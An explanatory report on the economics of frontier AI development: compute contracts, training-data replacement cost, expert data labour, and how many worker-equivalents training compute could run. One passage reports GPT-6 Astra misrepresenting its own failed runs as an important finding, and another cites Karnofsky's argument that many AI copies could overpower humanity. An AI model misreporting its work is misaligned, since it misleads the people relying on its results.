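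### Paying for compute years ahead

Developers reserve computing capacity early because it is scarce. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to Mint, with about half due by the end of 2030. These contracts cover serving customers as well as research.

Half of $900.9 billion over slightly more than four years is a little over $100 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But at fourfold annual growth, the rate would pass $100 billion within a year, so Anthropic would have to sign many more contracts to keep up its recent pace.

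Slowing down would also be expensive. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of the $518 billion total in an earlier draft of the filing was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. For example, if Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised, it has to pay the difference. The main exception is a contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

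Opinions differ on whether companies can keep raising this much money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The IEA is more cautious, because data centre investment now exceeds what companies can fund from their own balance sheets and depends on investor sentiment.

Buying compute at short notice is also expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter of 2026. The company attributes its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. It has therefore probably already contracted for most of the compute its researchers will have in 2027, and any extra labour, human or AI, will have to work with roughly that amount.

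## How much human effort is in the training data?

The largest group of people who contributed to a frontier model are those who wrote its training text. They don't appear in staff lists or compute bills, and most have never worked for an AI company or been paid by one. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and estimated that for most of them the training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much to write as the model cost to train.

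### What it would cost to type it all again

Kandpal and Raffel estimated replacement cost, which is what it would cost to make an equally useful dataset from scratch. They ignored quality and counted words, because developers often disclose how much text they used without saying what was in it. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

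Both assumptions lower the total. Thirty words a minute is slow for typing but very fast for writing, because it leaves almost no time to think. At that speed, the paper itself would have taken about two hours to write, but according to a footnote it took considerably longer.

Take a collection of 15 trillion tokens, about the amount the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model:

- 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words.
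- At 1,800 words an hour, typing them takes about 6.2 billion hours.
- At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 3.1 million person-years.
- At $3.85 an hour, it costs about $24 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel estimate that the text behind GPT-4 would cost 300 times as much as its training run, and the text behind DeepSeek-V3 6,000 times as much. Much of that difference arises because DeepSeek's final training run was much cheaper. Halving the cost of training doubles the ratio even if the amount of text stays the same, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much writing a model needs.

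They also checked the method against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which has about 40 million words. The method estimates that writing it would cost $85,560 and take 2.5 years of 24-hour days, or 11 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. The 15th edition actually cost $32 million, excluding printing, about 400 times as much.

Britannica therefore cost 80 cents a word. At that price, the 15 trillion tokens in the example would cost $9 trillion instead of $24 billion. Most web pages were written with far less care than an encyclopaedia, so the true figure for a mixed collection is probably somewhere in the very wide range between these two.

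The cost could be even lower than $24 billion. That estimate uses a very low price per word, but it may count too many words, because a developer that had to replace its data would look for the smallest collection that worked as well rather than order the same 11 trillion words again. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training models on the same text four times caused little loss of quality. If a developer could manage with a quarter of the text, the cost would fall to $6 billion.

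A word count also overstates human effort when the data includes duplicates or machine-written text. Unless the developer has removed the copies, a news story that appears on a hundred websites counts as a hundred stories. The K2 Team's 10 trillion machine-written tokens would count as $16 billion of human typing.

### What the estimate can show about pace

A developer can reuse the existing text for the next model, so that model does not require another 3.1 million person-years of typing.

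Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should fairly compensate the people whose writing they use, and they compared the cost of doing so with the revenue of ten companies. For eight of them, the text would cost more than 10% of a year's revenue, and for three it would cost more than the whole year's revenue.

They also describe an objection to this view. A software engineer might read a blog post about a programming language, use it to make their company's software much faster, and get a raise, but few people would say the engineer owes the blogger a share. This disagreement affects forecasts of AI progress only if courts or lawmakers force developers to pay.

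If that happened, the effect would depend on who had to pay. A single payment of $24 billion equals about seven months of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The payment would strain Anthropic's finances, but it could probably raise the money, whereas a university or a small company could not.

Replacement cost matters more directly once the free text runs out. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* puts the supply of useful public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. Kandpal and Raffel cite an Epoch AI figure that training datasets have doubled every eight months. At that rate, a developer that started with 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft AI did, would reach 300 trillion in a little over two years.

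Paying people to write more would not keep the trend going for long. Writing another 30 trillion tokens would take more than six million person-years and cost $48 billion at the minimum wage or $18 trillion at Britannica's price. Developers spend a lot on human data, but they buy much smaller amounts of much more specialised work.

### The people developers pay now

This paid work used to be simpler and much cheaper. Goldman (2024) recalls in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* that OpenAI was criticised for outsourcing work to Kenyans who earned under $2 an hour labelling data to make ChatGPT less toxic. One startup founder told Goldman that the standard for such work had risen within a couple of years from middle-school level to high school, then college, then expert.

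Experts now write example answers, compare a model's attempts, and correct its mistakes. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that by October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for such work. That is far above the usual rate. ForkLog reports that only about a fifth of contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI and others, earn more than $90 an hour.

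Developers also pay people to write tasks for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, describe a task as an instruction plus a grader that scores the result. For example, a task might instruct the model to summarise revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader would compare the result with a correct one.

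Each task has to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds, because the training method relies on differences between better and worse attempts. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The task writer also has to stop the model from cheating, for instance by looking up the fix for a software bug in a later version of the code, and this usually takes many rounds of revision.

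A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The simulated software costs extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack.

#### How many people is that?

The largest supplier with published figures is Mercor, a US company that hires experts for AI developers. In February 2026 it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). That is about $50 a day each, so the average contractor did very little work for Mercor. If they all earned $100 an hour, the highest rate Minfin gives, they did the work of about 2,700 full-time employees, or about 5,500 if they earned $50 an hour.

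Mercor has grown quickly since then. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June, and about two thirds of its revenue goes to contractors (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*). At $50 to $100 an hour, the contractors' share would pay for 6,700 to 13,300 full-time workers.

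Estimates for the whole industry disagree badly.

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, quoted by Inc. Russia | Spending on AI data, 2025 | Under $1 billion |
| *Feeding the machine* | AI developers' spending on data, 2025 | Over $10 billion |
| Inc. Russia | Annual revenue rate of Mercor, Handshake and Micro1, 2026 | About $3.5 billion |
| willdepue | Spending with all outside suppliers, 2026 | About $7 billion a year |
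| Gartner, quoted by Inc. Russia | Spending on AI data, 2027 | Almost $6.5 billion |

Gartner's figure for 2025 must cover a narrower category than the others, because Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and Mercor's 2025 revenue was about $360 million. The $10 billion figure looks too high. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article from The Verge, attributes most of it to about five companies, or close to $2 billion each. But ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments that year. The Verge article also warns that there are no good statistics.

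About $7 billion for 2026 seems the most plausible figure, although willdepue doesn't give a source for it. If other suppliers also pass on two thirds of their revenue to workers, at an average of $50 to $100 an hour, that would pay for 23,000 to 47,000 full-time people. Lower average pay would mean more people. The total also leaves out data teams inside the AI companies, which have been taking over more of this work, according to Barber and Denain.

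Much of this labour has to be repeated, unlike the work that went into the old web pages. A developer can reuse a task, but once the model solves it most of the time, the model has little left to learn from it and somebody has to write a harder one.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They divided the total revenue of the main data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the compute cost of training six models released that year, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B.

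The two totals cover different things. The revenue comes from all of the data companies' customers, some of whom may never have trained a language model, and pays for data that developers can use in many models. The compute cost covers one final training run for each of six models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they left out research before the final run, but the result depends largely on that choice.

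Final training runs used between 10% and 23% of research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If the same was true of these six developers, human data cost them 30% to 70% as much as research compute. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, nearly six times Scale AI's total revenue.

Zhu and Kang also compare data and compute costs for two models. MiniMax used about 140,000 training problems and about $500,000 of compute for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model. At $100 per problem, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, they estimate that the data cost $60,000 and the compute $360.

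The $100 figure is an assumption about what a human would charge. Neither example shows that anyone paid it, and problems that a developer collects from public sources or has another model write can cost almost nothing. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute if the $100 figure were ten times too high. This is true for these training runs, but each run started from a model that somebody had already pre-trained at much greater expense. Even if MiniMax did pay $14 million, that would be a tenth of its research compute spending in the first nine months of 2025.

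Zhu and Kang also found that spending on human data grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. Much of the increase came from Mercor, whose annualised revenue had just grown from $1 million to $100 million. They don't expect such growth to last.

Compute looks even larger by comparison in the 2026 figures. The $7 billion that outside suppliers receive in a year is less than Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Barber and Denain came to a similar view from earlier reports that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year and that OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

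### Could a shortage of human data slow progress?

A cheap input can still delay everything else if nothing can replace it, and willdepue argues that data is such an input. On this view, existing training methods are already good enough to automate most office work, but developers lack data about how people do it, much of which is in private files or in people's heads. Models are better at software than at accounting or legal advice because developers have far more data on software. The speed of automation would then depend on how fast developers can collect the missing data, and willdepue expects them to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

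*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues for spending more on each task. In its example, a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens are worth $15. One round of training on the task then uses $480 of compute, and five rounds use $2,400. A developer that saves money by buying a bad task for $100 would therefore waste $2,400 of compute training on it.

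The $15 is what customers pay for tokens from Grok 4, xAI's model at the time, which could be much more than the tokens cost to produce. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, the $2,400 would be about $360. Erdil and colleagues use the full price because a developer could have sold those tokens instead, which is reasonable as long as it has more customers than it can serve. They run a company that builds such tasks, so they benefit if developers accept the argument.

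People in the industry describe a shortage of supervisors. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another interviewee said that contractors need watching in case they have a language model do the job for them. More money brings in more contractors, but it doesn't immediately produce people who can supervise them, so output may grow more slowly than spending.

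#### What can replace it

The strongest evidence against a general data shortage comes from tasks that a computer can check. A person writes the task and the grader once, and the model produces as many attempts as the developer can afford. By Erdil and colleagues' figures, one round of training on one task generates 32 million tokens. A person typing 30 words a minute, working full time, would need almost seven years to write that much.

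According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and its models improved for 18 months through post-training and more reinforcement learning. This required good tasks, but not a much larger collection of human text.

SemiAnalysis noted in June 2025 that reinforcement learning worked best where answers are easy to check. A program can test code or compare a number with the right answer, but it can't easily check whether a legal strategy is wise. Developers can have another model grade such work against a list of criteria. Somebody still has to write the criteria, though, and the model being trained can learn to satisfy them without doing the job well.

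Developers can also generate training text directly, as the K2 Team did, or reuse a model's successful attempts at a task as examples in later training. Even companies that sell human data are automating some of its production. Micro1, for instance, produces video descriptions without human involvement. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1 keeps 80–90% of the revenue from ready-made data that it can sell to several customers. Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*, a profile of Micro1's founder, lists the development of models that need less training data as a risk to the business.

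By contrast, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Mercor's revenue so far is consistent with this claim, though Foody has an obvious interest in making it.

People also produce plenty of data without writing it specially for training. ChatGPT's users send about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*. If the average prompt has 20 words, that is 18 trillion words a year, more than in the 15-trillion-token example. Much of it is repetitive, and privacy limits how developers can use it, but it includes people's corrections of models' mistakes.

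Company records are another source of training data. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on internal data such as emails and work documents, and that it pays $100,000 to $2 million for a medium-sized company's records. The employees who wrote them will probably get nothing, so Kandpal and Raffel's question about fair pay applies here too.

#### Is data becoming the scarcer input?

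There is little sign that the leading developers are spending a growing share of their money on human data, as they should be if it were already holding them back. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 ran at about 3.4 times its 2025 rate, while Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Mercor is also one of the fastest-growing suppliers of human data and may be taking business from others, so the whole market is probably growing more slowly than Mercor.

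Even under willdepue's forecast, data spending need not grow faster than compute. It would rise from $7 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, roughly doubling each year. But ForkLog reports that OpenAI expects to spend $8 billion on experts and training environments in 2030, and it would take more than 12 customers of that size to reach $100 billion.

The need for human data is therefore unlikely to stop progress in fields like mathematics and coding, where a lot of compute can be used to train on one well-made task. It is more likely to slow progress in work that only an experienced person can judge, or that nobody has written down. AI research involves both kinds of work. A computer can check whether a new training method runs faster or gets a better score, but it may not be clear whether a research direction was worth a month of compute until long after the compute has been used.

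## How much human work could the training compute do if it ran AI instead?

Once a developer finishes a training run, it can use the same chips to run the new model. If the model can do human work, those chips can supply a workforce. Estimates of its size go as high as several hundred million workers.

### From operations to person-years

To process one token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its N parameters, which makes 2N FLOP. Training costs three times as much per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, and that takes another 4N or so. Training once on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. Dividing this by the cost of generating one token gives the number of tokens the same compute could generate:

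6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The rule is simplest for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of them, such as the largest K2-Horizon model, N is the number used per token, and it still cancels out.

Take a model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- The training compute could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 34 trillion words.
- At 30 words a minute, the speed Kandpal and Raffel assumed, a person would need about 19 billion hours to type them.
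- At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 9 million person-years.

This is three times the 3.1 million person-years it would take to type the training text. The ratio would be three for any dataset, since both calculations use the same writing speed.

The number of workers this represents depends on how long the training run lasted. If it lasted three months, the chips could do 9 million person-years of typing every three months, as much as about 37 million people. They would be equivalent to that many workers only if a word from the model is worth as much as a word from a person.

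There are good reasons to doubt that. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size, so it gives the same answer for a toy model and a frontier model trained on the same text. The implied price of labour is also far too low. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model on about 15 trillion tokens cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12 million. If that money could buy 9 million person-years of labour, each would cost between 30 cents and $1.30, and employers would have no reason to pay a researcher $330,000 a year.

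Chips are less efficient at generating text than at pre-training, which explains a little of this discrepancy. By Denain and Wu's figures, the same number of operations costs about 2.3 to 7.3 times as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If running a finished model costs that much more too, the 9 million person-years fall to roughly 1 to 4 million. The rest of the discrepancy must come from how much human work the tokens are worth.

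### Hundreds of millions of copies

The best-known version of the argument, in Karnofsky's (2022) *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, measures running time rather than words. Karnofsky imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He took his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses biological comparisons to estimate how much compute such a system would need. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running one copy. The training compute would then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

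That would be 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity if they tried. He saw this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

The answer depends heavily on how much compute each AI worker is assumed to need. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the compute that pre-trained the largest K2-Horizon model would run one worker continuously for about 680 years, or 3,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each. If work is measured in typed words instead, the same compute gives more than 9 million person-years, because that model needs only about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to produce 30 words a minute. The estimate of hundreds of millions of copies is based on a training run nearly 500,000 times as large as K2-Horizon's.

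The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used tokens, but compared them with thinking instead of typing. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. GPT-3's training compute could generate about 900 billion tokens, which a person thinking day and night would take 3,400 years to match. He then projected this forward to 2030:

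- He expected a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's.
- When developers divide compute between model size and data in the most efficient way, both grow with its square root. The number of tokens the compute could generate would therefore grow about 180-fold.
- GPT-3 was about four times too large for its training budget, which adds another factor of four and brings the total to 2.5 million years.
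- Developers may run short of text, though machine-written data would partly make up for it. He therefore lowered the growth from 180-fold to about 100-fold.

His central estimate was 1.8 million years of work, with a 50% chance that the true figure was between 400,000 and 10 million. (The factors he lists multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with that range.) He also expected the model to work five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months.

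*How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (rosehadshar, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that doing that much work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people, close to the entire labour force of Germany and more than all the world's software engineers. The calculation treats an AI year as 8,760 hours and a human year as 2,000, which is consistent with how Steinhardt counted. If the AI years were also 2,000 hours long, the answer would be 9 million people.

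The 2.4-month figure is harder to defend. A copy that runs five times as fast uses compute five times as fast, so the developer could finish the work in 2.4 months only if its chips could also have finished the training run in about that time. Elsewhere in the post, Steinhardt allows for a training run of up to 1.2 years. If training took that long, the same chips would also need 1.2 years to do the 1.8 million years of work, and the equivalent workforce would be under 7 million people instead of 40 million.

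Speed still matters for work in which each step depends on the one before. In a comment under rosehadshar's post, Tom Davidson, who has modelled how AI could speed up its own development, noted that adding copies may stop helping once serial thinking time or real-world experiments limit progress. A developer can run fewer copies faster, but they do less work in total. By Steinhardt's rule, making a model k² times as fast divides the total work it can do by k. Anthropic now sells a similar trade with its Claude Fable 5.2 model. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of the model, reports that customers can have it run 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. By the same rule, the extra speed would cost about 1.6 times as much.

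### How many tokens does an hour of research take?

How much human work the compute could do depends on how many tokens a model uses to do that work, not on how fast people type or think. A model can use far more tokens than a person would write, because it may reason at length before it answers, try several approaches and discard most of them. It also has to read files and test results, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one.

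A comment under *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough idea of the real number. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers cost about $22 per researcher per hour. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6, this would pay for at most about a million output tokens an hour. The commenter calculates that a person would take nearly three working days to produce that many, even at close to the speed of thought.

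The table shows how many person-years the 45 trillion tokens would provide under each assumption.

| Assumed rate of work | Tokens per person-year | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Typing at 30 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year | 4.8 million | 9.4 million |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year | 60 million | 750,000 |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute, day and night | 263 million | 171,000 |
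| One million tokens an hour, 2,000 hours a year | 2 billion | 22,500 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 400. There is a similar gap in prices. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a year of typing, or 4.8 million tokens, costs about $190. A 2,000-hour year of Anthropic's automated research costs $44,000, at $22 an hour.

The bottom row is the most relevant to research because it starts from what a model used while doing research. However, it rests on a single experiment, and the figure comes from a commenter's arithmetic, not a count of tokens. The figure could fall much further and still be large, since 22,500 person-years is about 140 times the central estimate of the labour that went into GPT-4 and more than four years of work for everyone at Anthropic. These comparisons hold only if an hour of the model's work is as good as an hour of a researcher's.

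### What the models can finish

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's jobs. It gave them 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing research projects, writing short research reports and making graphics. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

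In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work, and the criteria the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score does not mean they could do 65% of an employee's job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would have left a colleague who believed it worse off than with no experiment.

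In November, Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met an employee's standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

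This test is small, hard and limited to one organisation. A company using these models would let them try again and tell them what was wrong. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered, so the remaining tasks understate how much of the job AI can do. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work.

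A model's flawed work can still save labour if checking and fixing it takes less time than doing the task from scratch. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours, and checking and fixing a model's attempt takes four. The model has saved six hours, whether it used a thousand tokens or a billion. Running a thousand more copies would only help if the company had more people to check their output.

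Steinhardt expected this to be a problem in 2030. He guessed that a model could do several days of human work, which would take it several hours at five times human speed, before it needed a person to steer it. If each of his 1.8 million copies needed ten minutes of attention every five hours, 60,000 people would have to be on duty at any moment, more than ten times Anthropic's staff. In machine-learning research, he expected models to run the experiments and write them up while people chose the direction and judged the results.

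Models do worse on paid freelance work, much of which involves design software. The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, had matched or beaten the professional on 16.1% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best system less than eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The speed of this improvement matters more here than the score itself, because tasks like drawing a floor plan or designing a ring are quite unlike AI research.

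### Copies that make the same mistakes

Having other copies of the model check its work would save on human reviewers, but it is much less effective than using the same number of different people. Suppose ten reviewers each miss a certain kind of error one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten may miss it one time in five, no better than a single reviewer.

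Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The Remote Labor Index provides some indirect evidence. It tried AI judges in place of people, and they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. The Decoder explains that a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, and AI systems are worst at operating such software. The judges still ranked the models correctly, so they could be good enough to choose between two attempts, but not to decide whether either was acceptable.

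Being identical also helps the copies learn. When one learns something, the developer can update the parameters of all of them, whereas people have to teach each other. Steinhardt calculated that a million copies learning in parallel would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day. These updates would also spread any mistakes to every copy.

### The chips already have work to do

All these estimates assume that the chips used for a final training run are idle afterwards. In practice, the developer needs them to serve customers, test ideas and train the next model. At Anthropic, serving customers accounted for just over a quarter of the compute bill in the first half of 2026.

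On the other hand, final training runs use only a minority of a developer's research compute. A developer that set aside a similar share of its research compute for AI workers could run the workforce in these estimates without reducing the compute that serves its customers. It would have to give up some experiments, even though the AI workers would increase the demand for them.

The developer could also rent more chips. Steinhardt estimated that training GPT-4 used only about 0.01% of the world's computing resources, and thought that a developer with a strong enough reason might run ten times as many copies of its model as its training hardware allowed. He expected this multiple to shrink as training runs used a larger share of the world's computing resources.

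### Why the number keeps rising

The conversion from training compute to labour holds the model fixed, but developers soon produce cheaper models that do the same job. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

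These prices account for the number of tokens a model needs, so they include the cost of long reasoning even when the price per token is low. A fixed sum of money would therefore buy about 13 times as many worker-equivalents at a given standard each year. If a company's spending on compute also grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has been, the number would grow about 50-fold a year.

That is probably too fast for real work. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article about the same research, lists several of its limits: developers may train models specifically for the tests, a good score is not the same as useful work, and customers don't switch to the cheapest model whenever a new one appears. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits, which doesn't increase how much work a chip can do.

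The rate also depends on how new the capability is. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, but only about fivefold a year two years later. A task that AI has just learned to do properly, such as Epoch AI's basic charts, could therefore soon become almost free. At the average rate, an hour of automated research that cost $22 would cost about $1.70 a year later.

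The quality of the research would be the same, however. Better work can cost more per token. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $40 per million output tokens, 60% more than the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.6. Falling prices will let Epoch AI make as many charts as it wants, but it will need people to design its experiments until a model can do that properly, even at a high price.

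## Why do the estimates differ so widely, and which one bears on pace?

GPT-4 is a good model for comparing the counting methods described so far, because all of them can be tried on it. The one missing input is the size of its training data, which OpenAI has not published. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports a leaked figure of about 13 trillion tokens, though Our World in Data treats the size as speculative.

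At 30 words a minute, 13 trillion tokens would take 2.7 million person-years to type. But according to *GPT-4*, a page that reproduces more of the leak, the 13 trillion counts ordinary text twice and code four times, because the training run repeated them that often. People therefore wrote at most half of those tokens, which would take about 1.4 million person-years to type. Kandpal and Raffel estimate that the text would cost 300 times as much as the training run. If the run cost $40 million, the text would take 1.6 million person-years at the wage they use, $3.85 an hour, which roughly agrees with the estimate from typing speed.

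| What the count includes | Person-years | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Work by OpenAI's credited contributors | 114 (28–454) | How much work did the team do? |
| Development budget of $127 million, at $330,000 a year | 385 | How many experts could the same money have hired? |
| The same, with the hardware at its full purchase price | 2,500 | How much money did somebody have to raise, in salaries? |
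| Typing the training text | 1.4–2.7 million | How much writing did the model draw on? |
| Work the training compute could do by running AI | 19,500–8 million | How large a workforce could the same chips support? |

The typing time is at least 12,000 times the staff time. The last row has a wide range because it uses rates from a million tokens per hour of work, roughly what an AI researcher used in 2026, down to the speed of a human typist. GPT-4 could not have done the research at either rate.

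A leaked budget provides a check on the first row. According to *Report on Frontier Model Training*, an overview written when GPT-4 was the leading model, OpenAI expected to spend $89 million on staff in 2022. The top of the range, 454 person-years over two years, would have cost about $75 million a year, leaving very little for everyone else at the company. The true figure is therefore probably well below 454 person-years, unless the budget excluded stock.

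All five rows could be correct. People draw wrong conclusions when they use the answer to one question as the answer to another, usually by making one of four errors.

### Drawing the boundary arbitrarily

The number of people it takes to build a model depends on who is counted. In the LessWrong post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, software engineer snewman had to decide this to estimate how much AI could add to the human research workforce.

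snewman guessed that a leading company could run 140,000 AI researchers at once. They would work day and night and with fewer distractions, so they might do as much as a million people. On the human side, snewman counted 10,000 people: 5,000 at the company, and 5,000 elsewhere who publish papers or contribute to free software and datasets. AI would therefore multiply the workforce by about 100.

This leaves out the chip industry, as noted in a footnote. If chipmakers and their suppliers brought the total to 500,000 people, the same million worker-equivalents would only triple the workforce. By contrast, Tom Davidson suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". If there are 50 of them and the AI systems are just as good, the multiplier is 20,000.

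A labour estimate used for forecasting should count only the work that AI is going to take over, so it should include researchers but not technicians in chip factories. The technicians' work still limits progress through the number of chips they produce each year, which needs its own estimate.

### Counting a stock as if each model used it up

GPT-4's training data reportedly included text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many other developers use. If ten models train on the same 1.4 million person-years of writing, counting all of it for each model gives a total of 14 million person-years, ten times the actual amount. The leaked token count contains the same error on a smaller scale, because it counts a page again each time the training run repeats it.

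This error produces absurd forecasts. If GPT-4's 284 contributors had to supply 1.4 million person-years of work, they would have needed about 4,900 years.

Hardware is also partly a stock, since Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost only a twentieth of the purchase price of its chips. But OpenAI could not recover the months those chips were in use for GPT-4, so a developer that already owns enough chips still has to wait for a training run to finish.

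### Using the average instead of the next step

GPT-4 was once among the most expensive training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, estimates that the largest data center could repeat it more than 20 times a month, and that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do so over 225 times a month by the end of 2027. At the first rate, one run takes about a day and a half of the site's capacity. The effort that originally went into GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to build again, and an even poorer guide to how long it would take to build something better.

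Averages over several models have the same weakness, because the effort changes from one model to the next, as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop overall. Someone who looked only at final runs would have concluded that progress required less compute than before, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

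Developers also partly choose the size of a step. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 for longer but released it sooner because of competition.

### Turning dollars into hours

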